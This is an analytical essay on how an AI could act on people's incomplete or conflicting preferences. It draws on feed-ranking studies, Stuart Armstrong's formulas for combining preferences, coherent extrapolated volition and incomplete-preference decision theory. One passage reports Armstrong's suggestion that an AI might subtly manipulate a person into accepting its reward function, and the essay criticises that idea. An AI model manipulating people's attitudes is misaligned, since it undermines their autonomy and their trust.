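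Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the other side, and less hostile almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

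A feed ranked by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half from Twitter's engagement ranking, so a larger pool might have included polite tweets from opponents that people would have been happy to read. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, most of the problem went away. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes young adults who arranged their own news feeds. These feeds had less in common with an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered ones did, but they contained about as much news from across the political divide.

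The lopsided feed also illustrates why an AI that targets reflective preferences can't rely only on what users say they want. A user who asks for more tweets like this one is still expressing a first-order desire, even though he is reporting it instead of acting on it. He may sincerely ask for more jokes about the other party and also wish he enjoyed them less. A feed built on his answers would avoid serving his worst impulses but would still serve a taste he doesn't endorse, because nobody asked him what he thought of it.

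### How many people use the controls

Platforms could give users controls and let them decide. In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a reminder to stop scrolling that teenagers could switch on. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports testimony from an August 2026 trial of Meta, Instagram's owner. A former Meta data scientist told the jury that the company had rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because of its effect on core metrics. *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool while omitting it was barely used* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives a higher adoption figure than Stanciuc's title, 1 or 2% of accounts. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that use had since improved significantly, and Meta later made the feature a default in its accounts for teenagers.

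Even the higher figure is far below the 23% of adults whom Allcott and colleagues found to be moderately or very interested in setting limits. If teenagers were equally interested, 230 in every thousand would have been interested in limits, but at most 20 turned the reminder on. About a fifth of those who left it off would then have been interested in limits, almost the same share as among all teenagers. An AI could therefore infer almost nothing about whether a user was content from their leaving the reminder off.

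Meta had told the public that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. They may have valued it, or they may have kept it on because people tend not to change settings. The same tendency could explain why so few turned it on, so both figures are poor evidence of endorsement.

The way a company offers a control makes a large difference. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues attribute the high uptake of their limits partly to the surveys, which took people through the process step by step. They note that most big platforms and phones have similar tools, but few people use them, partly because they are buried in menus. *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a study of a small recommendation service with user-adjustable settings, also recorded plenty of activity, with 248 changes of settings in 53 days. People who join such a trial are presumably keener than most to adjust their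 recommendations.

Who sets the limit also matters. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments, with more than 870 participants in total, in which researchers told young adults to keep their social media use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. The great majority of those asked to cut back went over their limit, and their mental health did not improve. People in Allcott and colleagues' study chose their own limits, had an app to enforce them, and used social media less. But the limit tool raised their well-being by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. An AI that helps Owen stop scrolling therefore needs to justify this by his wish to stop, because it may not make him any happier.

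Newer controls let people describe what they want. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a months-long test at Meta with adults in the United States and Canada. Under each post, a language model suggested reasons, specific to that post, for wanting less of it. The system then removed posts that clashed strongly with what a user had said, much as values screen out a craving in Hubin's account, and ranked the rest by both stated preference and predicted engagement. Users disliked 2.74% fewer posts and dismissed 1.70% fewer. When Meta added the new buttons without changing the ranking, neither dislikes nor dismissals fell significantly.

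Xu and colleagues also tested whether Meta's ordinary ranking model already captured the preferences people had stated to the new system. The model predicts how likely a user is to press "show less" on a post. At the 90th percentile, its predictions were 0.208 for posts that matched the user's stated preferences and 0.199 for posts that clashed with them, so it barely distinguished between the two. This is direct evidence that a system trained on behaviour can miss attitudes that users are able to state. But Xu and colleagues concede that people who rarely touch the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking, so the system still falls back on first-order desires for users who say nothing.

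Interviewing users might draw out more of what they think. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people who answered an interviewer's questions added many preferences they had not written down, and approved the longer list. But they did not prefer the resulting feeds. One problem was that the interviews did not establish which preferences mattered most, so a minor dislike could count as much as a major interest.

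### Where fallback goes wrong on a feed

First-order fallback works well for what people look at but badly for how long they keep looking. Hardly anyone has a view on whether they want to enjoy videos of glaciers, and an AI does no harm by showing them to someone who does enjoy them. But the desire for one more post is partly created by the posts before it and, as the payment experiment suggests, by last month's use as well. Counting that desire at full strength therefore rewards the platform for creating it. Users' silence doesn't justify this, because so few of them find the control that would let them object.

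Exclusion avoids this but would remove far too much. Milli and colleagues had to ask each participant about twenty tweets one at a time, and nobody could do that for everything they see in a week, so a feed that showed only what people had endorsed would be nearly empty. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about 69% of social media use would remain if people had no self-control problems, and exclusion would remove most of that too. In their brief, they put the cost of overuse in the United States at roughly $20 billion a year, and the benefit users get from a single large platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion.

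A designer could use different defaults for the two kinds of desire. An interest in a subject or a person would count unless the user disowned it. The urge to continue would count only up to a limit the user had chosen in advance. The AI would offer this limit at the start, and overriding it would take a few minutes. Allcott and colleagues suggest a similar distinction between features that are merely engaging and features that people would reject when choosing ahead of time. They admit that this distinction is hard to draw in practice, and autoplay might be welcome to someone cooking dinner but unwelcome to the same person in bed. Still, Ruth would lose very little by setting a generous limit and forgetting about it, and Owen would get back half of every session.

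Teenagers are a harder case because many may have no settled view about how much they want to use social media. Allcott and colleagues think adolescents may show little demand for such tools for this reason. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that from December 2026 American teenagers can switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and that parents who supervise an account can make this the default. The change is part of an $18 billion settlement. Meta has also agreed to cut minors off at night and during the school day, according to Chatterjee (2026), in *Lights out, Instagram off?* The opt-out helps only teenagers who already have a view, or whose parents do. The cut-off protects the others, but overrules a seventeen-year-old who has thought about it carefully and wants to talk to her friends at midnight.

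## Armstrong's procedure for combining preferences

A limit on scrolling deals with a single desire, but an AI that tried to act on everything a person values would constantly run into gaps and would need one procedure for handling them. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a procedure in a March 2018 post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, and reworked it in a research agenda the following year. The AI turns one person's incomplete and contradictory preferences into a reward function, a rule that scores every possible future. It then aims for the future with the highest score.

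Armstrong didn't think there was one correct way to combine preferences. He thought people had tried to do it too elegantly, either by ignoring most human values, as he believed hedonistic utilitarians do, or by studying a tiny part of the problem, such as trolley dilemmas, in great detail. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he aimed only for an adequate result and set two conditions. The result must not be disastrous by the standards of the person's current values, and a strong value must strongly influence the result unless the person's other values firmly oppose it. Exclusion fails the second condition because it ignores strong desires that the person has never judged. First-order fallback fails it when someone mildly disowns a strong desire, because it then gives that desire no weight.

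### Weights and endorsements

The AI begins with statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement *v* a weight *w*(*v*), from 0 to 100, for how strongly the person accepts it. A statement gets a weight of zero if the person has no opinion on it or has considered it carefully and found it irrelevant, so the weight alone does not distinguish a missing attitude from a neutral one.

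Each statement also has a degree of endorsement, θ, between −1 and 1, for each reward and for every other statement. Armstrong explained the idea to a puzzled reader with three remarks about weight. "I want to be thin" endorses a reward for slimness, and "I want to be fat" endorses the opposite reward. "I don't want to care about my weight" has a negative endorsement of both, which is the equivalent of disowning a desire. To get the reward function, the AI adds up the support for each reward *R*, replaces any negative total with zero, and combines the rewards in proportion:

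Σ [ max(0, Σ *w*(*v*) × θ(*v*, *R*)) × *R* ],

where the inner sum runs over statements and the outer one over rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose a woman's wish to be slim has weight 0.5 and her wish not to care about her weight has 0.7. Her slimness then counts for 0 rather than −0.2, so the AI stops helping her to slim but doesn't start fattening her up.

A meta-preference is a preference about other preferences, and in this scheme it raises or lowers their weights. If an addict's craving has weight 10 and her wish to be rid of it has weight 7, the craving still counts for 3. Exclusion, first-order fallback and Hubin's screen would all reduce it to 0. In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong defends the milder treatment with the example of someone who vaguely wants to live up to a formal standard of behaviour but strongly loves a particular person. The vague wish should not cancel the love.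 That seems right, but the same rule gives little protection to an addict who only weakly wishes to be rid of her craving.

### A view the person has not formed yet

Suppose the woman likes bacon and wants to stay slim, and liposuction would let her have both at no cost. She has never thought about liposuction, so her wish to avoid it has weight zero. An AI that used only her present weights would book the operation.

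Armstrong supposes that her eventual view depends on how she first hears about the operation. If the description begins "lazy people can cheat by", she will come to object, but if it begins "efficient people can optimise by", she won't. The AI therefore considers many possible futures and averages the weight her objection would have in them. It leaves out futures in which she never thinks about the matter and futures in which the AI itself has unduly influenced her. The predicted weight is

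*W*(*v*) = Σ *p*(*h*) × [ ∫ γᵗ *w*(*v*, *t*, *h*) d*t* / ∫ γᵗ d*t* ],

where *p*(*h*) is the probability of future *h* among those that remain, *w*(*v*, *t*, *h*) is the weight she gives the objection at time *t* in that future, and the integrals run from now onward. Armstrong suggests setting γ to 0.999 per day, so a view counts for more the sooner she forms it and the longer she keeps it. An objection of 0.8 that she forms after a year and never gives up counts for about 0.56. One that she holds for the first month and then drops counts for about 0.02.

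If the objection has weight 0.8 in half the futures and 0 in the other half, its predicted weight is 0.4. Suppose also that bacon has weight 0.6 and slimness 0.5, and that without the operation she can have only one of them.

| Weight of her objection | Score with the operation | Best score without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.4, the average | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The AI arranges the operation, although in half of the futures she would rather have avoided it. This is a reasonable bet, because she gains 0.5 if she turns out not to mind and loses only 0.3 if she does. But she may never hold an objection of weight 0.4. If the AI waited for her to form a view, she would end up with 1.1 or 0.6, an average of 0.85, compared with 0.7 if it acted immediately. Once the AI has fixed the weight at 0.4, however, it has no reason to wait, since nothing she decides later will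 change the score.

The result also depends on which futures the AI includes. With these numbers, it leaves her alone only if she would object in more than five eighths of them. Armstrong called the choice of futures "vitally important" and left it for later work. The choice is hard because both descriptions of liposuction are slanted, yet people hear slanted descriptions from friends and magazines every day. A designer who considered the sceptical friends a normal part of her life and the magazines an undue influence could reverse the decision.

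Armstrong uses predicted weights for every value, including those the person already holds. This can correct mistakes. Many people want to be slim because they think it will make them healthier or raise their status. The AI could consider imaginary futures in which someone becomes slim without gaining health or status, find that she no longer cares about slimness, and serve the deeper wish instead. Another of his examples is more troubling. A person sees himself as disciplined and is determined to lose weight. The AI predicts that he will find it unpleasant, give up, and come to accept his foibles, so it gives his present determination a low weight. By the same reasoning, if an unwilling addict would probably stop struggling and learn to defend his craving, the AI would do little to help him resist it now. It would override his current attitude with one he dreads acquiring. A designer could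 avoid this by using predictions only where the person has no current view, but the AI would then correct fewer mistakes.

### One-step hypothetical questions

The 2019 agenda aims to capture a person's preferences at a particular time, not an average of them over later years. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. The designers supply the assumptions, and the AI makes most of the inferences. Armstrong proposed using one-step hypothetical questions to fill in preferences the person isn't currently thinking about.

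*One-step hypothetical preferences* counts as such a question any brief event that makes someone picture a situation and judge it. A friend might ask something, or a television in the background might show something striking. The person has to think about it but doesn't have to answer. Nobody could put so many questions to a real person. Armstrong intends the AI to predict how the person would react to each question if it were the first one in, say, a week, so that no earlier question has changed them.

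The questions can cover things the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a tribe of them today. Armstrong sees this as a tentative first step toward coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But Armstrong wants the reaction of the person as they are, not that of a wiser version of them.

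First reactions can depend heavily on wording. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives two judgements someone might make about sacrificing a life to save a relic. One is that a mere object with sentimental value is never worth a life. The other is that the relic is easily worth even ten lives, because millions have worshipped it. Each judgement involves a single comparison, and a person could plausibly make either, depending on what the question brought to mind.

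A reader asked Armstrong whether his questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices they might have made differently. He replied that they do a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other more often than answers to everyday questions do, but thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with liposuction, because the two slanted descriptions are one-step hypotheticals and the AI again gets 0.8 from one and 0 from the other. Keeping the questions short prevents the AI from wearing someone down over months, but one loaded word can still decide the answer.

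It is also doubtful that the first reaction is the best one to use. Armstrong (2019) worried in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* that one or two questions about a violin would change the person's attitude to it and taint any further answers. A commenter asked whether the first answers were the tainted ones instead. On Lewis's theory the commenter has a point, since people usually react before they have fully imagined the thing.

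Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, includes one way to be cautious about unstable answers. An imaginary robot answers the same questions phrased in many ways, and one of its meta-preferences reduces the weight of each preference by the standard deviation of the answers. Applied in full to the objection to liposuction, this would subtract 0.4 from an average of 0.4, leaving nothing. An objection whose weight is always either 0.8 or 0 would survive only if it appeared in more than half of the phrasings. The AI would then go ahead with the operation more readily, because discounting uncertain preferences makes an AI cautious only when those preferences favour acting.

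### When meta-preferences conflict

Suppose the woman wants to live by self-discipline, with weight 0.8, and also wants to live spontaneously, with weight 0.5. Each of these meta-preferences fully disowns the other. If the AI reduced both at once, it would be unclear whether to subtract the original weights or the reduced ones. Armstrong's solution is to put all the values in some order σ and adjust each one using only those that come before it:

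*W*σ(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σ θ(*u*, *v*) × *W*σ(*u*)),

where the sum runs over the values *u* that precede *v*. The AI does this for every possible order and averages the results. With two values there are only two orders.

| Order | Self-discipline | Spontaneity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-discipline first | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spontaneity first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Her liking for bacon gives the reward for eating it a weight of 0.6. Self-discipline subtracts 0.55 and spontaneity adds 0.25, so her divided attitude halves the weight to 0.30.

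The method always produces an answer, even when values refer to each other in a circle, and it lets the weaker side keep some influence. But small changes to the method give very different results, and Armstrong told readers who weren't interested in the mathematics to skip it because "there is no real insight here". He applies meta-preferences to other values as well as to rewards. If self-discipline and spontaneity are about her liking for bacon, rather than about the reward for eating it, the liking becomes a third value in the ordering. The three values can then be ordered in six ways, and the liking averages about 0.52 across them.

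A commenter on the 2018 post suggested that the AI instead adjust every value by the values that refer to it, and repeat this until the weights settle. If the AI keeps Armstrong's floor of zero, self-discipline settles at 0.8 and spontaneity at 0.

| Method | Weight left for bacon |
| --- | --- |
| Settle the meta-preferences, then apply them to the reward | 0.30 |
| Put the liking for bacon in the ordering | 0.52 |
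| Adjust repeatedly until the weights settle | 0 |

If she also wants to stay slim with weight 0.4, bacon wins under the second method and loses under the other two. Nothing in her attitudes favours one method over another. The commenter pointed out that their method can also fail to settle. If both meta-preferences had weight 0.5, their weights would switch between 0.5 and 0 forever.

Armstrong accepts that much of his method is arbitrary, but hopes the details won't matter as long as every version avoids disaster. This is a fair defence for minor decisions, such as what to have for breakfast, but a much weaker one for the architect choosing whether to accept a partnership. Neither choice would be a disaster, but the details could still determine how she spends the next ten years.

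He also lets people's views about the procedure influence it. If someone thinks that higher-order preferences should always take priority, the AI could consider that view when deciding how to combine their other preferences. But the AI also needs a method for combining views about methods, and Armstrong uses his original one. He doubts that many people have strong intuitions about how to combine preferences, and suspects that those who do mostly want to benefit some particular value. The designer's choice of method would therefore stand for almost everyone.

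### People with few or poor meta-preferences

In the toy model, the robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins as they pass on a conveyor belt. It prefers a red cube on the floor to one on the belt. Its preferences about blue eggs are weaker, and this one is so weak that it disappears, which leaves the robot with no basis for comparing an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else. Armstrong's procedure fills the gap by giving situations with an egg on the belt the same average value as situations with an egg elsewhere. An egg therefore gets a positive score at some points on the belt, even though the robot dislikes any object moving along it. Armstrong agrees that this goes against common sense.

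The robot avoids this problem because its meta-preference that only the bins should matter is stronger than its preferences about the belt and cancels them. A person who had never thought about which of their preferences should matter would have no such meta-preference, so an accident of the arithmetic would remain in their reward function. The people with the most gaps are also likely to have the fewest meta-preferences that could correct a bad guess.

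Other people have meta-preferences that would do harm. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic but critical response, points out that people often describe ways of reasoning about their values that would be disastrous if an AI adopted them. Someone might sincerely say that only consistent preferences should count, without noticing that this would rule out many of their friendships. Armstrong told another critic that he would give more weight to people's ordinary preferences when their meta-preferences are terrible. But then somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person's own attitudes no longer settle the question.

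The same response argues that too much of the agenda is designed by hand. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features for computers to look for, then did much better with larger models, more computing power and almost no human-designed features. Learning what people value might go the same way. A large trained model could well guess better than Armstrong's formulas, but it would still have to treat a missing attitude somehow. With the formulas, a critic can at least find the step that produced 0.30 and object to it.

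Both approaches can also find values that aren't there. A commenter on the 2018 post imagined John, who has no values and chooses at random between sleeping, collecting flowers and killing cats. Armstrong admitted that the AI would need to assume John resembles other people, and would probably classify him as something like a "crazy basic human". Some of what real people do is also random or habitual, and an AI with the same assumptions could easily mistake it for evidence of an attitude.

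### Situations far from ordinary life

Most people firmly oppose slavery and assume that slaves want to be free. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong asks what to make of a species bred to enjoy serving. Freeing these beings might not benefit them, but creating them still seems wrong when robots without consciousness could do the work. A person can have a settled attitude toward slavery but none toward this case, because these beings lack the wish to be free that slaves normally have.

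Under Armstrong's rule, the AI automatically applies a penalty to such situations, treating the missing attitude as a mild dislike. The 2019 agenda describes this penalty as slight. Armstrong concedes that it partly overrides the person, who may not share his caution, but their other preferences can outweigh it if they are strong enough. He mentions that the elements of traditional ideas of sexuality already no longer always go together, and that people can be quite happy with this on reflection.

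A reader gave Armstrong a better argument for the rule than his own. An AI that searches for the best possible outcome will tend to pick ones it has overrated. Suppose it is choosing between a familiar outcome worth 10 and a thousand strange ones worth 5 each. If it overrates just one of the strange outcomes at 12, it will choose that one, whereas underrating one at 2 doesn't change its choice. The AI should therefore make low estimates where it knows least. Armstrong said he would think about the argument, and when someone asked him four years later, he agreed with it.

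Another reader worried that the penalty favours the present for no good reason. People in a happier world who had never conceived of liberty would presumably find our world strange. Armstrong answered that he was trying to combine the values of a specific person at a specific time, so that person's current values would necessarily have a special status. This seems right for an AI that acts for one person. The penalty also fits the intuition that whims about puddles are safe to indulge, because puddles are familiar. It could even stop the liposuction, since the operation scored only 0.1 higher than the alternative, although Armstrong had far stranger situations in mind.

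### Compromises and unwelcome answers

The AI's average can be a weight that the person never holds. In Armstrong's example, a value will end up with a weight of 0 or 10, with equal probability, so the AI gives it a weight of 5. Whichever weight the person ends up with, the AI pursues something they never quite believed. They might therefore want their own values to match the AI's. If the AI counted this wish, it would have a motive to push the person toward 5, which is the kind of influence the method was supposed to exclude.

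Other people want the opposite. Armstrong calls this problem "You're not the boss of me!", because many people would reject on principle any account of their preferences that came from a machine. He suggests ignoring the objection if they would reject every answer equally, and taking it into account if they would mind some answers less than others. The 2019 agenda sensibly proposes involving the person in building the reward function. It also suggests that if the function is safe enough, the AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that anyone who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more. Secretly changing someone's attitudes toward their desires would also be an odd way to respect those attitudes.

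Averaging is particularly bad for people who want all or nothing. Armstrong describes people who accept total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being) and much prefer it to a mixture that is 99.99% utilitarian. A weighted sum would give them the mixture if they had any other values. He allows for a preference for simple values, but admits that preferences about the final result are hard to fit into his framework.

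Armstrong makes a good case that compromise often works. The agenda mentions an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The woman with the bacon could eat it only on Sundays. But compromise requires options that can be mixed, and the architect can't partly become a partner.

Weighting also assumes that a person's values have a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions neglect the possibility that values are incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. If the architect were exactly balanced between the partnership and her free weekends, a slightly higher salary would tip her toward the partnership. Many people in her position would feel just as torn after the raise. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives each option a single score, so a small improvement to one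 of two tied options always breaks the tie.

For what he calls identity preferences, which are about the kind of person one wants to be, Armstrong proposed a smoothed version of the minimum instead of addition. If one plan gave the architect 10 as a designer and 0 as a friend, and another gave her 4 as each, addition would favour the first plan, 10 to 8, while the minimum would favour the second, 4 to 0. The minimum better suits someone who could not bear to fail completely as a friend. The smoothed version still needs a common scale, and whoever designs the procedure has another choice to make.

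### From combining preferences to extending concepts

In January 2020 Armstrong tried combining preferences by hand, on his own ranking of the Star Wars films. He was sure which film was best and which was worst, but the order of the others didn't exist until he worked it out, and he thought he would have reached a different one in another mood. He took this as evidence that people construct their preference orderings. He also began to doubt whether some of the meta-preferences he had used were really meta-preferences, and concluded that if the category was unclear, that part of the agenda needed improvement.

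By September 2022, when he appeared on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022), Armstrong was concentrating on a narrower problem, how an AI should extend a concept to cases unlike those it learned from. For example, an AI that can recognise hot dogs might have to decide whether a new kind of sausage in bread counts as one. The willing slaves pose the same problem for the concept of slavery. Armstrong described the new aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values", instead of aligning it to idealised values that people already have.

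This aim suits the woman who has never thought about liposuction, because the most an AI can do for her is extend her other values in a way she could accept. If she already had an attitude that the AI didn't know about, a reasonable extension could still differ from it.

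## Coherent extrapolated volition and acting only on what is settled

Armstrong's procedure always produces a score, even for someone who has never thought about the question. An AI could instead act only where a person's attitudes settle the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky built a version of this rule into coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. He meant it for humanity as a whole, but several of its parts apply to gaps in one person's attitudes.

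In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were".

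That last condition draws on second-order desires. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

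Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to count only the desires that a person would want it to count. Taken literally, this is exclusion based on the attitudes people would have after extrapolation. Hubin's whim about the puddles would count if the man in the rain, after thinking about it, wanted it to count, and would be excluded if he still had no view.

Extrapolating someone's wish to be better can settle other questions. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone who is unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about thousands of decisions that depend on it. The architect who is divided over her ambition wishes to be two different kinds of person, who would want different things on most weekends.

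### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three terms for what can go wrong, and warned that they were ad hoc. Spread is the extent to which an extrapolation leads to several probable answers, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. They might agree at once, need years of education and argument, or find the wish incomprehensible.

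The woman who would object to liposuction after one description and accept it after another has a spread volition. An ambivalent person who would resent whichever desire won may have a muddled one. But spread also covers answers that are fixed but unknown to the AI, so an AI that measured only spread could mistake an unknown attitude for a missing one.

When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

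In a later remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, not that the volition will be coherent. Where the extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". To satisfice is to accept what is good enough without looking for the best.

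Extrapolating further may not close the gaps. A forum discussion, *CEV*, opens by arguing that people who behave much alike from day to day have wildly different ideals, so agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. The argument is about different people, but it could also apply to one person. The architect is conflicted about a single job today, and twenty imagined years of partnership might make her a very different person than twenty years of free weekends would.

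One contributor to that discussion suggests striking off an addict's desire for heroin if the addict, once free of it, would be glad to have lost it. This seems a good test for heroin, but it would not help the architect, because she might well be glad of her ambition if she kept it and just as glad to be free of it if she lost it.

### Admissible rankings

Decision theorists have a formal rule for acting on what is settled. It replaces a person's single ranking of outcomes with a set of admissible rankings, *R*. If each ranking *u* in the set gives every option a score, then

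*x* is better than *y* if and only if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*y*) for every *u* in *R*.

The AI must never choose an option when a better one, in this sense, is available.

In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, the philosopher Ryan Doody uses the set of all complete rankings that fit the comparisons a person does make. If the person can't rank two options, some rankings in the set put one first and some put the other first. Opposed second-order desires need slightly different treatment, since no ranking can meet the requirements of both. The natural solution is to have each ranking meet the requirements of one.

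For the architect, one ranking could reflect the view that her ambition should determine her choice, and the other the view that it should not. Suppose she can accept the partnership (A), decline it and keep her weekends (B), or accept it on slightly worse terms (A-minus).

| Option | If ambition should win | If it should not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: the partnership | 10 | 2 |
| B: free weekends | 3 | 8 |
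| A-minus: the partnership on worse terms | 9 | 1 |

A is better than A-minus because it scores higher on both rankings. B is not comparable with either, because it scores lower on the first ranking and higher on the second. A and B are not equally good, because then any small improvement to B would make it better than A, yet improving B to (4, 9) still leaves the two rankings opposed. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) takes this insensitivity to small improvements as the hallmark of incomplete preferences.

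An AI could turn this into a rule for action in two ways. A permissive AI may choose any option that no other option beats, so it could pick A or B. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this view to the economist Amartya Sen, who was concerned with people who must choose before they have finished ranking their options. The permissive rule exposes the AI to exploitation. A cautious AI acts only if every ranking puts the same option first, so it risks paralysis, and here it would do nothing.

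The permissive rule can also allow options that nobody would pick. Suppose a smaller firm offers the architect a job that scores 4 and 3. Neither A nor B beats it on both rankings, so a permissive AI could take it, even though it comes first on neither ranking, nor on any weighted mixture of the two. Doody gives a similar example, with a cake that is barely healthier than apple pie and barely tastier than blueberries. A stricter rule, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows only options that come first on some admissible ranking. This excludes the cake and the bad job. But if the smaller firm's job scored 7 and 6, the stricter rule would also exclude this decent compromise unless the admissible set included a ranking between the two extremes.

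### Trading down in two steps

Suppose the permissive AI accepts the partnership for the architect in March. In June it trades the partnership for free weekends, since B is not worse than A. In September the firm offers to take her back on worse terms, and the AI accepts, since A-minus is not worse than B. She started with 10 and 2 and now has 9 and 1, so she is worse off however her conflict should be resolved. If the firm charged her for each change, it could profit from her indecision.

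This is a version of the money pump, a sequence of trades in which someone ends up paying for what they could have kept for free. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses such sequences to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including the requirement that preferences be complete. The broader argument is that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit a single utility function is liable to choose an option that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and no better in any other. *there are no coherence theorems* sets out and disputes this argument.

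The architect's AI was allowed, but not required, to make each trade. The usual reply is therefore to add a policy of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The AI gave up A in June, so under this policy it would refuse A-minus in September and keep B. It could still be indecisive between A and B, but nobody could lead it from A to A-minus.

A drawback of the policy is that the AI's choices now depend on its history. Suppose free weekends disappoint the architect, and B falls to 2 and 5. Her AI still can't accept A-minus, because it once gave up A. Another AI, acting for someone with the same attitudes and the same two options, could accept it if A had never been on offer. Each refusal also rules out more options, so over time the AI will increasingly behave as if it had a complete ranking that depends on the order of the offers.

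The policy would be even worse if she made up her mind. If she comes to side wholeheartedly with her ambition, only the first ranking remains, and A-minus beats B by 9 to 2. An AI that still refused the firm's offer would be denying her the better option only because she was once undecided. The policy should therefore lapse when she forms the missing attitude, and the AI would have to distinguish a settled view from a change of mood.

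A different solution gives each ranking a veto. *Why Not Subagents?* treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that accepts a trade only if all its members prefer the new option. The committee would never trade A for B, so the sequence can't begin. But if the architect started with B, the committee would keep her there, so the outcome would depend entirely on which option she had when the AI was switched on.

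Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He uses the example of a choice between a scuba diving holiday and a safari, and concludes that the relation between someone's preferences and what they may rationally choose is subtler than theorists usually assume. The architect's case supports him, because an AI that remembers what happened in June has a reason to refuse an offer in September that it could otherwise accept, even though nothing about A-minus or B has changed.

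### Opaque sweetening

Sometimes an AI must act without knowing which outcome its action will bring. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a puzzle about such cases. In Doody's version, there are two closed boxes. If a coin landed heads, the larger box contains a voucher for a ski holiday and the regular box one for a beach holiday. If it landed tails, the vouchers are swapped. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. You have no preference between the holidays, and a dollar would not give you one.

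The larger box offers the same chances of the same holidays plus a dollar, so it seems obvious that you should take it. But if the coin landed heads, you would be choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and if it landed tails, between the beach with a dollar and skiing. You have no preference in either case, so it is hard to see why you must take the larger box.

We can reuse the scores from the architect's case for the holidays. Skiing scores 10 on the first ranking and 2 on the second, the beach scores 3 and 8, and a sweetener adds 1 on each ranking.

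| | Heads | Tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger box | 11, 3 | 4, 9 | 7.5, 6 |
| Regular box | 3, 8 | 10, 2 | 6.5, 5 |

The rankings disagree in the heads and tails columns, but both favour the larger box in the average column. An AI that averages before checking whether the rankings agree must therefore take the larger box, and Hare cautiously prefers this view. An AI that compares the boxes separately for each way the coin might have landed may take either box.

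Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend taking the larger box against the argument that you may defer to a fully informed version of yourself, who would not prefer it. They imagine choosing whether to receive a sweetener on heads or on tails. You know that your informed self would not be indifferent, because that self would know how the coin landed. But you should be indifferent now, so knowing that your informed self would have an attitude doesn't always permit you to adopt it.

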